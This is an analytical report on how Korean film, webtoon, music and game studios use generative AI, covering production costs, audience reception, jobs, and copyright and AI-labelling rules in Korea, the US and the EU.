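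The companies that don't yet use AI may be harder to persuade. In the first half of 2025, 27.7% of companies that had never used AI were willing to adopt it. By the end of the year, only 16.6% of non-users planned to. If every willing company had gone ahead, the share using AI would have reached about 42% based on the first survey and 43% based on the second. So the growth may have come mostly from companies that were already willing, with few of the others changing their minds. However, the two surveys may have worded the question differently, and video tools have improved a lot since.

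Company figures can also understate how many people use AI. Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Become the Alchemist of Content?* reports that 72% of game professionals use it, while KOCCA's survey for the first half of 2025 found that 41.7% of game companies did. Some staff probably use AI without a company policy, and large studios, which employ more people, may have adopted it sooner.

### From a sketch to a finished shot

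Filmmakers began using image generators in about 2022, for concept art and storyboards. They could not generate longer scenes because a character's face and surroundings changed from one shot to the next (조현나, 2026, *AI는 영화를 어떻게 바꾸었나*). Newer tools can generate several shots at once from a storyboard, which makes it much easier to keep a character looking the same.

The entertainment company CJ ENM combined these tools with real actors in *The House*, a 60-minute horror film released in May 2026. (Some English coverage calls it "Apartment", the meaning of its Korean title.) When Jeong Chang-ik, who leads the company's AI studio, wanted a particular camera angle, he drew it and gave the sketch to Google's image generator Nano Banana. Another Google model, Veo, turned the resulting image into video. The actors performed in front of a green screen, and the team placed them in the generated building.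 *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026) describes these steps on the website of Google Cloud, which sells the tools.

One actor said he could see the finished backgrounds while he performed, according to UPI's *CJ ENM premieres AI-hybrid film as Korea movie industry seeks answers*. On an ordinary green-screen set, he would have had to imagine them.

Written instructions often aren't precise enough to generate a complicated scene with AI. For a rooftop fight in a short film, Park Sin-woo's team built a digital model of Seoul's Yeouido district and used it to guide the video generator Kling. The software copied the faces, expressions and movements of real actors. In another short, *The Old Man and the Piano*, the software could generate piano playing with nearly the right rhythm, but not a performance of the film's own piece. Hwang Se-jun, who directed the AI work, had two pianists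 practise the music for a week, filmed them from several angles and gave the footage to ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Chen (2026), in *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers*, calls the result one of the film's most convincing moments.

The makers of *Steelay*, a 90-minute robot film released in October 2026, generated all the images with AI in 15-second clips (박, 2026, in *15초를 90분으로…100% AI 제작 영화 '스틸레이' 공개*). The film needed at least 360 of these clips. The team discarded roughly 13,000 options, or about 36 for every 15 seconds on screen, and hired human voice actors to avoid the odd sound of AI speech (Baek, 2026, in *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films*).

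*Raphael*, a 138-minute science fiction film that opened on 25 November 2026, went further. Its makers planned and wrote it themselves but used AI to generate the voices, music and sound effects as well as the images, according to *AI movie 'Raphael' impresses visually, lacks fresh plot* (Baek, 2026).

AI tools changed so much during *Raphael*'s 14 months of production that its three directors kept remaking scenes. At first they generated a video, then a voice, and then matched the lips to the words. Partway through, a new tool could generate picture and sound together, but its scenes didn't match the tone of the ones they already had. In 김철홍's interview with the directors, *끝없이 다시 만들 수 있는 세계에서* (2026), Moon Shin-woo says they also had to give up parts of the story and direction. CJ ENM had a milder version of this problem with *The House* and went back to improve earlier shots when a better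 version of Nano Banana came out. Investors in such films have to accept that the film may look dated by the time it opens, or that the team will spend more money to prevent this.

Most viewers will probably see AI in ordinary productions that use it for one small task. The visual effects company Westworld used AI to make a lion and a change of seasons for the television drama *모두가 자신의 무가치함과 싸우고 있다*. 조현나 reports that no other Korean company could obtain a digital lion and finish the shots in time. Westworld's AI team also removes objects from live footage, adds new ones, and, before filming starts, shows directors how a creature will move.

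AI can also help with the script. Moviekick, a Korean writing tool, takes the user through seven stages, including the idea and the characters, instead of producing a complete screenplay at once. Film students at two universities use it to practise writing feature-length scripts, which their courses rarely have time or money to film.

When studios use AI depends on what they are making. 박주하 and 조성빈 (2026) found in *영상 콘텐츠 제작과 생성형 AI 활용의 연관성 연구* that makers of live-action content used it more than expected in planning, while makers of graphics and animation used it more in pre-production, when artists design what will appear on screen.

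### How much does it save?

Four productions have published enough detail for a rough comparison:

| Production | Minutes | Time | Cost | Human performance |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| *Cat Biggie* (2025) | 60 | 5 months | – | None (no dialogue) |
| *The House* (2026) | 60 | 4 days of filming | $337,000 | Acting |
| *Steelay* (2026) | 90 | 6 months | Under about $750,000 | Voices |
| *Raphael* (2026) | 138 | 14 months | – | None |

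*Cat Biggie* is CJ ENM's animated series about a cat who becomes father to a chick. Six people used AI to make its 30 two-minute episodes in five months, including the planning and character design. The company normally needs three to four months to make five minutes of computer animation, according to Kidscreen's *CJ ENM goes all in on AI*. At that pace, the series' 60 minutes would have taken three to four years, so AI made production seven to ten times as fast. The saving in labour could be larger or smaller, because CJ ENM didn't give the size of its usual team. The series was also an easy test because it has no dialogue and so needs no lip-syncing, and it was a showcase for the company's own AI system.

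Jeong said *The House* cost no more than a fifth as much as a comparable conventional film, which would put the conventional version at about $1.7 million or more. Park estimated that a live-action version of his short with ordinary effects could have cost between 5 billion and 10 billion won. That isn't the amount AI saved him, because nobody would have paid that much for a short film. Without AI, he would have written it differently or dropped it.

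*The House* cost about $5,600 a minute, compared with up to $8,300 for *Steelay*. A film with real actors can therefore cost no more than a fully generated one, at least if the actors finish in four days. The comparison is loose, because a horror film set in one building is simpler to make than a robot battle, and CJ ENM may not have counted the full cost of its own studio and staff.

Jeong said that with AI, a scene of a character drinking coffee in a café costs about as much as one of the same character defeating a monster. Savings therefore depend on how much a production would otherwise spend on effects and sets. Suppose these take up 60% of a fantasy film's budget and 10% of a family drama's. If AI cuts those costs by 80%, the fantasy film becomes 48% cheaper and the family drama only 8%. *Lessons from the Box Office Failure of ‘Run to the West’* (Jung, 2025) cites estimates of 30 to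 50% savings for productions that keep human actors and use AI for effects. Those figures are plausible for fantasy, but a romance set in two flats would save much less.

This helps explain why so many early AI films feature robots and ruined cities. Another reason, according to Jeong, is that most image generators were trained mainly on Western pictures and tend to produce images that are too realistic or too dramatic. Filmmakers avoid the problem by setting their stories in space or the future, where the flats don't have to look Korean.

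AI is also shifting studios' costs from fixed spending towards subscriptions and usage fees, according to *생성형AI 동영상 제작 기술이 문화콘텐츠 기획 방식에 미치는 구조적 변화* (2026), a study based on 12 expert interviews and five productions. A studio with few permanent staff can stop a project early and lose little, but it pays for every clip it discards. If each of *Steelay*'s discarded options had cost 5,000 won (an invented price), they would have added 65 million won to a budget of up to 1 billion won. The time people spent reviewing them may well have cost more.

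Filmmakers can also save money without AI. Yeon Sang-ho, the director of *Train to Busan*, made his 2025 film *The Ugly* for around $150,000, less than half the cost of *The House*, and it sold more than a million cinema tickets.

### Comics, music, games and translation

A webtoon artist sketches the panels, draws the outlines, colours them and adds backgrounds, usually to a weekly deadline. AI can help most with the repetitive later steps. In 2021 Naver Webtoon, the largest Korean webtoon platform, introduced a tool that spreads colour across a drawing when the artist picks a shade and clicks. But KOCCA's survey for the first half of 2025 found that comics companies used generative AI mainly for management work, and advertising companies mostly for marketing and public relations. A company counted as an AI user may therefore not have released any work made with AI.

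In music, software can sing a demo, the rough recording that songwriters use to sell a song, so a composer doesn't have to hire a singer for each attempt. It can also help a singer release a song in several languages. In 2023, HYBE, the company behind BTS, released a single by the singer MIDNATT in six languages. He recorded all six versions himself, and software corrected his pronunciation using recordings of native speakers. This was a novelty then, but *Raphael*'s makers have since used AI to generate an entire soundtrack.

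Game studios have the highest rate of AI use in KOCCA's figures, partly because a large game needs thousands of objects and textures that no player looks at closely. Some studios also give players AI tools. In Krafton's life simulation *inZOI*, players can generate patterns for clothes and turn pictures into three-dimensional objects. The game sold a million copies within a week of its early release in March 2025. It is the clearest example here of a Korean work with generative AI that sold well, although most people presumably didn't buy it for the AI tools.

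Cheap translation matters more to a Korean studio than to an American one, since few people abroad speak Korean. The Asia Business Daily column says AI has made localisation, the adaptation of a work for another market, much easier. But someone who knows both languages still has to check the result. The Korean word *sinbu* can mean either a priest or a bride, and *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (Baek, 2026) calls a character in *Raphael* the "last human bride". He is the last Catholic priest, as Baek's review of the film two weeks later correctly explains. The same mistake in a dubbed film would ruin the plot, though it isn't clear whether a person or software made this one.

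#### Zeta

On Zeta, users create characters and chat with them by text, and AI writes the characters' replies. The studio doesn't write a finished story, so it has no script to translate or scenes to remake. Instead, its costs rise with use because every reply takes computing power.

The analytics firm WiseApp estimated that Koreans spent more hours on Zeta, an AI storytelling app, than on ChatGPT in June 2025, even though ChatGPT had several times as many users. This is better evidence of demand than praise at a film festival, but free use of the app doesn't prove that people would pay for it or watch an AI film. Zeta's users may like it because they can change the story, which a film doesn't allow.

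*Raphael*'s co-director Jung Joo-won similarly said in the interview that an AI film that imitates human actors and is shown in an ordinary cinema will only ever be a substitute. He said filmmakers should instead show things nobody could film or change how people experience films.

### Will people buy a ticket?

The first big test of AI in Korean film went badly. *Run to the West*, a fantasy film that opened in October 2025, was the first Korean feature to use AI throughout production, according to The Korea Times' *‘Run to the West’ puts AI at the center* (2025). Its director, Kang Yoon-sung, had made the hit *The Outlaws* and believed AI could help revive the film industry. He filmed real actors outdoors and used AI for the creatures and action scenes. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the film in its first week, and some compared its AI creatures to YouTube Shorts clips, Jung reports.

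Even a cheap film needs far more viewers than that. Suppose a ticket costs 10,000 won and the producer keeps 4,000 after the cinema and distributor take their shares. A film that costs 1 billion won, the upper limit for *Steelay*, would need 250,000 viewers to recover its budget from cinemas. The producer could also sell streaming rights, but they won't fetch a high price if few people wanted to see the film in a cinema.

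The 2025 slump in Korean cinema can explain some of *Run to the West*'s low attendance, but not most of it. Admissions fell 13.8% that year, and revenue from domestic films fell 39.4%. *The Ugly*, released the same year, drew over a hundred times as many people as *Run to the West* did in its first week.

The films of 2026 look better, but reviewers still find the stories weak. UPI called *The House* "fairly forgettable" and said it had visible flaws. Baek wrote that *Steelay* had some awkward movements, and that *Raphael* avoided the sudden changes in appearance common in AI videos but told an overly familiar story. Two critics at the magazine Cine21 disagreed about *Raphael*, and one gave it four times the other's score. According to the magazine's *라파엘 (Raphael) 상세정보*, the harsher critic wrote that the film wasn't yet ready to be judged, while the other was waiting for AI films to have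 more complete stories.

Baek concluded in a November survey of AI films that technical novelty hadn't brought box-office success. Reliable admissions figures for *Steelay* and *Raphael* would show whether better images have changed that, but *Raphael* has been in cinemas for less than two weeks.

Yeon Sang-ho doubts that better images will be enough. He used AI to make a four-part spin-off series in two weeks and was pleasantly surprised by its characters' acting. But he pointed out that studios spend fortunes making films look real and then cast actors everyone recognises. He argued that viewers want to see a particular actor, while AI produces common patterns instead of an individual. However, Zeta's users seem to become attached to characters no actor has played, and animated characters such as Mickey Mouse have succeeded without a famous face.

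### What happens when people know?

Korean readers objected to AI well before it could make a film. In May 2023, readers of a new fantasy series on Naver Webtoon noticed oddly drawn hands and other inconsistencies, suspected AI and gave the first episode very low ratings. The studio said it had used AI only for finishing touches. Amateur artists then posted protests against AI webtoons on the platform's pages for beginners. Many feared that companies had trained AI on their drawings, which they would consider unfair even if the results looked good.

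K-pop fans have similar worries. The boy band Seventeen included AI-generated scenes in the video for its 2024 song "Maestro". When press coverage suggested that the group was also experimenting with AI in songwriting, Woozi, a member, said publicly that humans wrote and composed all of the group's music. Fans of an idol group pay partly for a relationship with its members, so doubt about who wrote a song can do more damage than a strange-looking background.

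Protests are a poor guide to what ordinary audiences think, because satisfied people rarely complain. Sales are also hard to interpret. *Run to the West* was openly an AI film and, by many accounts, unconvincing, so we can't tell from its failure whether people stayed away because of the AI or the quality. Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same work and telling only some people that AI made it. Any difference in ratings between the groups must then come from the label.

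Horton, White and Iyengar ran six experiments with 2,965 people for *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023). Participants valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even if they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work. They also valued it less when they believed a person and AI had made it together. Seeing art labelled as AI-made next to art labelled as human-made raised their opinion of the human artist's creativity.

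The experiments tested art, not Korean dramas or webtoons, and they took place when AI images were newer and worse. Participants also gave up nothing by rating a picture poorly, while a fan who has waited a year for the next season of a drama may complain about AI backgrounds and watch it anyway. Still, the result suggests that better software alone won't remove the resistance, and that studios could profit from advertising human work.

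It also gives studios a reason not to disclose their use of AI where the law allows. CJ ENM's Baek Hyun-jung expects the boundary between AI films and ordinary ones to disappear, as it did with computer graphics. Viewers would then judge a lion in a television drama by whether it looks like a lion. A studio that hides its use of AI and gets caught might do worse than one that disclosed it from the start, though none of these experiments tested that.

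### Who loses work?

KOCCA says AI changes what people do more than it eliminates jobs, with workers who can use AI absorbing existing roles. But if one illustrator using AI takes over the work of three, the other two lose their jobs even though the role survives.

The study based on 12 interviews also found that small mixed teams are replacing large specialised ones, and that new roles are appearing, such as prompt engineer, a person who writes instructions for AI. The 12 experts can describe these changes well, but they are too few to show how common the changes are.

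Individual productions show which jobs are most exposed to AI. *The House* needed actors for only four days and used no exterior sets or location crew. *Steelay* employed voice actors, but *Raphael* did not. Westworld hired specialists in compositing and painted backgrounds for its AI team, because someone still has to make the generated parts fit the filmed ones. Experienced people who can judge and repair AI work may therefore do well, while beginners lose the simple tasks that used to train them.

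Game companies have begun to change their hiring. Krafton announced in late 2025 that it would become an "AI first" company, and it froze most recruitment except for AI and new game development. It also offered staff money to leave. The freeze doesn't prove that AI had already replaced anyone, since companies also cut hiring when they expect lower profits and may prefer to give AI as the reason.

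The effect of AI on jobs is even harder to isolate in film. The culture minister said the number of commercial Korean films fell from around 60 a year to about 20 in 2025, and blamed a lack of investment. A set builder who lost work that year most likely lost it because fewer films were financed.

The industry responds that lower costs will allow more productions. Many people want to make them. The Korean Film Council received 134 applications for about eight grants for AI features in 2026, 조현나 reports. But the number of films would have to rise sharply to make up for smaller crews. If AI let studios make a film with 40% of the usual labour, and output returned from 20 films to 60, the industry would need as much labour as 24 conventional films. That is slightly more than in 2025 but far less than in earlier years, when the industry made 60 films conventionally.

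Audiences would also have to watch these films, and they have been going to the cinema less. More production would help a young director with an unfilmed script more than it would help a set builder, because AI films need stories but not sets. Pay could fall even where jobs survive, since anyone who can learn the tools can compete for the work.

### Does cheaper production give Korea an advantage?

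Korean studios get no lasting advantage from tools that anyone can rent. *Steelay*'s makers used foreign services, including Seedance, Kling and Google's, and 박 reported in September that no Korean company yet offered AI video generation. The Chinese models Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and MiniMax's H3 rank in the top ten of a blind test in which people compare videos, and their developers are courting filmmakers around the world. Jung reports that Staircase Studio AI, in the United States, plans 30 films for less than $500,000 each, in the same range as the budgets of *The House* and *Steelay*.

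AI could even weaken Korea's existing advantage in production costs. In a hypothetical case, an effects-heavy series costs 10 billion won to make in Korea and 30 billion in America, mainly because Korean crews earn less. If AI replaced most of the crew's work and cost the same in both countries, the totals might fall to 3 billion and 5 billion. A streaming platform would then save only 2 billion won by choosing the Korean series, instead of 20 billion.

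A studio that quickly learns to keep a character consistent across a whole film could sell that skill until the software does it automatically. That period can be short. Halfway through the production of *Raphael*, a new tool replaced the directors' method of matching lips to speech.

Korean studios' knowledge of Korea is likely to be a longer-lasting advantage. The makers of *The House* needed a building that people in Seoul would recognise, and they had to use their own sketches and reference images to steer the software away from Western designs. A foreign studio would find it harder to notice when a design looked wrong, but it can hire Koreans who would notice. *KPop Demon Hunters* has already shown that an American studio can succeed with a Korean subject.

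CJ ENM's case for AI, as Baek Hyun-jung makes it, is that cheaper production would let studios keep rights that they sometimes give up for financing. Suppose a studio has 10 billion won and wants to make a drama that costs 20 billion. If AI cuts the cost by 40%, to 12 billion, the studio has to raise only 2 billion instead of 10 billion, and can borrow it or bring in a minority investor. The studio then keeps the rights but also takes on nearly all of the risk.

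This benefit could last even if everyone uses the same tools, since it doesn't depend on Korea having better ones. It would go mainly to studios that have their own money and a story people already like. Studios with neither would face more competition, because cheap production also lets thousands of other people make films. *기술이 허문 장벽, 관객이 세운 경계* (이자연, 2026) describes three years of foreign AI films, from blockbusters to art films, with very mixed results. As films become cheaper to make, marketing could take up more of the budget, and AI gives a small Korean studio little help competing with famous Disney or Nintendo characters.

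## What do copyright and AI-labelling rules mean for funded companies?

A fund that buys into a webtoon studio is mostly paying for rights. The fund's stake won't sell for much a few years later unless the studio owns its characters, can stop others from copying them and can license them abroad. Generative AI makes ownership less certain because copyright protects only what people create. If a studio has AI draw its main character, it may be unable to stop others from selling toys of that character.

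Labelling is a smaller problem because Korea's new AI law mostly puts the duty on companies that offer AI services, not on studios that use them. However, European rules apply directly to some studios.

### Who owns a work made with AI?

Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as "a creative production that expresses human thoughts and emotions" (The Korea Times, 2024). No Korean statute or court decision deals specifically with works made by AI, according to Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Most guidance therefore comes from the Korea Copyright Commission, the public body that registers works, and a court could disagree with it.

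The Korea Copyright Commission's *Guide to Preventing Copyright Disputes Related to Generative AI Outputs* lists three ways a person can contribute enough to an AI-generated work to gain copyright. An artist can give the AI an original drawing whose creativity remains visible in the result, creatively edit the output, or creatively select and arrange several outputs. A prompt alone usually isn't enough. *South Korean Copyright Office Issues AI Guidance*, law firm Baker Botts' summary of the Commission's separate registration guide, adds two more ways, which are repeated refinement and inpainting, where the user has the software redraw chosen parts of a picture. Both count only if the user really controls the result.

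Even then, copyright covers only the human contribution. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2025) has presented the film *AI Suro Buin*, made with generative AI, as a milestone in its registration policy. The Commission registered the film as a compilation, which protects the choice and order of the shots but not each shot. The makers of *Steelay* could probably claim at least this protection, since they selected every clip themselves. Nobody else could sell the finished film, but someone might be free to print one of its robots on a T-shirt, unless a person had designed the robot first.

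The lack of copyright in purely AI-made output matters more for a company that depends on licensing than for one that sells a finished film. According to the Commission's guide, anyone may translate, adapt or film such output without infringing the right of adaptation. Even if a company's artists contribute something, it may get only weak protection. 김, a law professor, argued in April 2026 that courts should first set aside everything the machine produced and then give the rest "thin" protection, which would stop close copies but few others.

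Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so registration is optional. Registration creates a legal presumption about who the author is and lets the owner claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. These damages go up to 10 million won per work, or 50 million won for intentional infringement for profit. Those sums are very small compared with a drama's budget, so the presumption is probably worth more to an investor. But the Commission checks only the paperwork. Applicants have to separate the human parts from the AI parts themselves, and a certificate doesn't prove that they did so honestly.

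Entirely human work may not belong to the studio either. As Kwon and colleagues explain, a company can be the author of what its employees create in their jobs if it publishes the work in its own name. Freelancers keep their rights until they sign them away. Korean law also presumes that a general transfer of copyright excludes the right of adaptation unless the contract mentions it, so a studio can own a webtoon without having the right to turn it into a drama. If a writer and an artist create a joint work and their contributions can't be separated, both must agree to any licence.

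### What if the output looks like someone else's work?

The person who enters the prompt is generally liable if the result infringes someone's copyright, according to the Commission's guide. A court would have to find that this person had access to the earlier work and that the two works are substantially similar in expression, not just style.

The guide gives the example of a user who keeps asking for a small blue penguin with a red helmet and goggles until the software produces something like Pororo, a famous Korean cartoon character. A court would probably find infringement even if the developer had never trained the software on Pororo. Opinions differ on whether training the software on a work counts as access to it when the user has never heard of the work. If it does, a studio would be liable for a resemblance it had no practical way to foresee.

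Some AI suppliers promise to cover their customers' legal costs in these cases, but only under certain conditions. The guide reproduces the March 2025 terms of an unnamed foreign supplier, whose promise lapsed if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Under such terms, a studio that edits a picture heavily to gain copyright in it could lose the supplier's protection, while a studio that leaves the picture unedited keeps the protection but has no copyright in it. Copyright is surely worth more than the protection for a picture of a main character, but it may not be for a minor background in a weekly comic.

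### A number one song with "0 copyright fee"

In March 2025, the Korea Music Copyright Association (KOMCA), the country's largest collector of songwriting royalties, began requiring anyone registering a song to guarantee that AI had played no part in writing it. KOMCA cited the lack of clear legal standards, according to Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea’s largest music copyright collective just banned registration of songs*. Even a chord suggested by an AI tool in ordinary music software made a song ineligible.

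KOMCA had no reliable way to check whether songs were made with AI. Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea’s KOMCA ends ban on AI-assisted songs* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 8,540 songs by 29 writers who had each registered more than 200 works in 2024, and concluded that 60.9% were probably composed with help from AI. These writers averaged 294 songs each, so they were hardly typical. The auditors also selected them by their output in the year before the ban, so the figure is better evidence that AI use is hard to police than that people were breaking the new rule.

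On 3 August 2026 KOMCA replaced the ban with a rule that allowed an AI-assisted song to be registered if a person had made a "substantial and leading" creative contribution and disclosed which tools were used for what. Kim (2026), in *Korean Music Copyright Association Withdraws Registration Criteria for 'AI-Generated Music'*, reports that the board withdrew the rule on 25 August because the culture ministry and the National Assembly wanted a discussion across the cultural sector first.

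KOMCA still refuses songs made entirely by AI, but its policy on songs made partly by AI is less clear. Withdrawing the amendment would seem to restore the ban, but Pyo (2026), in *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond*, says creators have no clear guidance.

On 13 November one of these songs, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", released under the name MEOMURU, topped Melon's Top 100, Korea's most closely watched music chart. According to Pyo (2026), in *AI music tops local chart*, two people at Glorywave wrote the lyrics and used the music generator Suno for the melody, arrangement and vocals, which they then refined. The Korea Daily reported the commercial result in its headline, *'0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026).

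KOMCA decides whose royalties it collects, not what copyright protects, so the two writers own their lyrics whether or not it registers them. Without registration, they lack the usual way of getting paid when a broadcaster uses the song. KOMCA deals only with compositions. The recording has separate rights, and its owner can earn money from streaming. An investor in a music company that uses AI should therefore value the recordings and the compositions separately, and expect little from the compositions for now.

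The uncertainty affects much more than one song. *KOMCA seeks rules for AI music* (Park, 2026) reported on 30 November that more than 73% of music creators in a survey had used AI in their work or intended to. KOMCA was again asking for rules. Melon and two other streaming services reject tracks generated only from prompts, but they don't flag songs made partly with AI.

### Can AI developers train on Korean works without asking?

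The AI and IP fund is meant to back both AI companies and IP owners, but the two groups want opposite things from the law on training data. Free training data would make Korean AI models cheaper to develop, but it would deprive the owners of webtoons, songs and dramas of income from selling licences to the developers.

In December 2025 the National AI Strategy Committee, the government's highest AI policy body, sided with AI developers. Its draft action plan proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Stephens quotes the aim of letting developers use works "without legal uncertainty" in a critical blog post, *Korea's AI Action Plan*. Developers would pay after using the works. The committee wanted the culture ministry to prepare the change by the second quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee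 faces backlash*.

Park (2026) reports in *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance* that creators' groups rejected the plan in a joint statement in January, arguing that it would weaken their control over their work and damage the cultural industries in the long run. Losing that control would also cost them money, because they could no longer name a price and refuse permission until it was met. To claim payment afterwards, they would have to discover the use, prove it and probably accept a rate that someone else sets.

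The committee softened its position two days after the statement, telling copyright groups that "use first, compensate later" wasn't meant for works with clear owners and an existing market, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. If that limit stays, the approach wouldn't apply to most of what a culture fund would want to buy. A popular webtoon, for example, has a known owner who already sells licences.

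Developers reply that they don't need permission. CCIA (2024), an American technology trade association, told the Copyright Commission that training is already fair use under Korean law, which allows unlicensed use of a work if the use doesn't conflict with the normal ways of exploiting the work or unreasonably harm the author. CCIA argued that training extracts facts and patterns, which copyright doesn't protect, and that the public never sees the copies, so they can't replace the original in the market. It also argued that any single work has only a limited effect on a large model.

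This account of the copies is reasonable, but it leaves out what the model does afterwards. A music generator can compete directly with the songwriters whose work it learned from, and Korean courts consider how a use affects the market for the original. In February 2026, the culture ministry and the Commission published guidelines, which don't bind courts. They treat commercial use as clear infringement if it replaces the market for the originals, but exempt some data analysis (Asia Business Daily, *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*).

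The exception has stalled, or at least moved more slowly than planned. In a letter of 14 May, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), rights holders were still urging the government to drop it, and there are no known reports that it had become law by early December.

#### The broadcasters' lawsuits

The courts haven't settled the matter either. The three main television broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training its AI on their news without consent. At the first hearing, in September 2025, Naver replied that its terms of service gave it the right to use the news, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*. Yoo (2026), in *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*, reports that Naver relied on both its contracts and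 fair use in court on 8 September 2026. Coverage since then has not reported a judgment.

A ruling might not help culture companies much. If the court decides that the contracts allowed the training, it won't need to consider fair use, and a webtoon artist who never signed such a contract will learn nothing new from the decision. The broadcasters' second lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in February 2026, could be more informative. It was the first by a Korean broadcaster against a global AI company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.

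Foreign court rulings can affect Korean studios that rent AI tools. On 31 July a court in Munich found that the AI music generator Suno had infringed the rights of the German collecting society GEMA by training on its songs without a licence. The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs, and Suno said it would appeal. A Korean label that depends on such a tool might have to pay more for it or replace it halfway through an album.

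The risk is greater for a funded company that trains its own model. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), automatically collecting data from websites can break Korean rules on databases, unfair competition and computer networks as well as copyright. A licence for the training data would be more reassuring than a lawyer's opinion that fair use covers it.

### Who has to label AI content in Korea?

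Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its labelling rules apply to "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI systems or use them to offer AI products or services. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a studio that only puts AI-made pictures into its own film counts as a user, and users don't have to label anything.

Shin & Kim illustrate this with software that makes an actor look younger. Companies that develop the software or offer it to film producers as a service have duties under the Act, but a producer who uses it in a film and a streaming platform that shows the film do not. The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog, has said that comics platforms must tag AI files, but the science ministry's guidelines don't support this for a platform that only distributes finished work.

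An operator has to tell users in advance that its service uses generative AI and label what the AI produces. The label can be visible or a hidden mark that software can read, but an operator that uses a hidden mark must also tell the user at least once. The rules are stricter for deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic sound, pictures or video that people can't easily distinguish from reality. A video deepfake normally needs a visible label throughout. For an artistic or creative work, the operator can put the notice where it doesn't spoil the viewing, such as before or after the film.

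According to Inven Global's *The AI Basic Act is in Effect*, a game studio is a user if it uses AI to paint a forest for its game, but it becomes a service provider if players can talk to an AI character that answers in real time. By this test, Scatter Lab has to label Zeta, and Krafton probably has to label the tools that generate patterns in *inZOI*. CJ ENM is a user when it makes a film with Google's tools, but it would become an operator if it rented its own AI system to other studios.

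A webtoon artist who removes an AI tool's mark from a picture isn't at fault under the Act, the government has confirmed, according to Asia Business Daily. Readers could therefore see a comic full of unlabelled AI pictures even if every company involved obeyed the law.

Since 1 June 2026, a separate advertising rule has required companies to disclose when an AI-generated "virtual person" promotes a product, according to Chambers' *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI related advertising*. A studio that licenses an AI character to a cosmetics brand could need a label on the advertisement even if the drama the character appears in doesn't have one.

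The science ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where someone suffers serious harm, according to the US International Trade Administration. Fines could therefore start in late January 2027, about when the K-Culture Value-Up Fund might be making its first investments. The maximum fine for a missing label is 30 million won, or about $23,000 at the late October exchange rate, according to The New Publishing Standard, and a company could easily lose more money than that if fans felt deceived and left.

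### What changes in America and Europe?

Copyright depends mainly on where someone uses the work, so a Korean licence holder relies on American law in the United States and on each country's law in Europe. The American rule on authorship is close to the Korean one, which helps exporters. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the output.

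The closest case to a Korean webtoon is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic whose author wrote the text and generated the pictures with AI. In 2023 the US Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the pictures. By April 2026 the office had registered more than 6,000 works that combine human and AI-generated material (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*). Applicants have to disclose the AI-generated material and leave it out of their claim.

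Early copyright registration is more valuable in America than in Korea. According to an article from Taiwan's intellectual property office, an owner who registers before an infringement begins, or within three months of publication, can claim statutory damages and legal fees in America. A small Korean studio may be able to afford to sue there only if it can recover its legal fees.

The European Union's rules on marking AI content began to apply on 2 August 2026. Suppliers of AI generators have to mark their output so that software can detect it, although generators already on sale got until 2 December. The EU differs from Korea on deepfakes, because anyone who uses AI professionally to make one has to disclose it, including a studio that only rented the tool. This duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU see the result.

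The EU counts a picture as a deepfake only if it resembles real people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic. An obviously drawn background doesn't qualify, but a realistic AI street in a drama might. In fiction and other clearly creative work, the studio can disclose a deepfake discreetly. The maximum fine for a large company is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, it is the lower of the two. In both cases, the fine could be far more than the Korean one.

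### A webtoon with AI backgrounds

Suppose a fund is considering a studio that owns a romance webtoon. A freelance writer created the story, a staff artist drew the characters, and AI generated the backgrounds from prompts. The studio wants to adapt the webtoon into a live-action drama, with a few AI-generated street scenes, and sell it in the United States and the EU. Korean and American law would treat the parts in much the same way:

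| Part | Does copyright protect it? | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Story and dialogue | Yes | Drafts; writer's contract, including adaptation rights |
| Characters | Yes | Dated sketches; artist's employment contract |
| Backgrounds made from prompts | No | Prompt logs; name and terms of the AI tool |
| Backgrounds the artist repainted | Only the artist's changes | Versions before and after |
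| Layout of the panels | Yes, if creative | Storyboards |
| Filmed scenes in the drama | Yes | Contracts with the director, cast and crew |
| AI street scenes in the drama | No, but the editing can be | Prompt logs; editing files |

The unprotected backgrounds hardly matter, because a rival could copy an empty café from the webtoon but not the couple arguing in it. It would matter more if AI had also designed the characters. Suppose a buyer would pay 10 billion won for the whole property, 6 billion for the story and 4 billion for merchandise featuring the characters. The story's value would be fairly safe, but the merchandise's value would depend on trademarks and unfair competition law, which can protect a name or a logo better than they protect a face from every angle. The fund would be sensible to offer less, or to require the studio's artist to redraw the characters before it invests.

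In Korea, neither the webtoon nor the drama would need an AI label, because the studio is a user of AI. The studio would need a label if it released an app that let fans chat with the male lead. The United States has no general federal rule requiring a label on the drama, but the studio would have to disclose the AI backgrounds and street scenes when it registers the works with the Copyright Office. In the EU, the studio would not need to put a visible label on the drawn webtoon, but the drama would need a short notice, perhaps in the credits, if its AI streets look like real ones.

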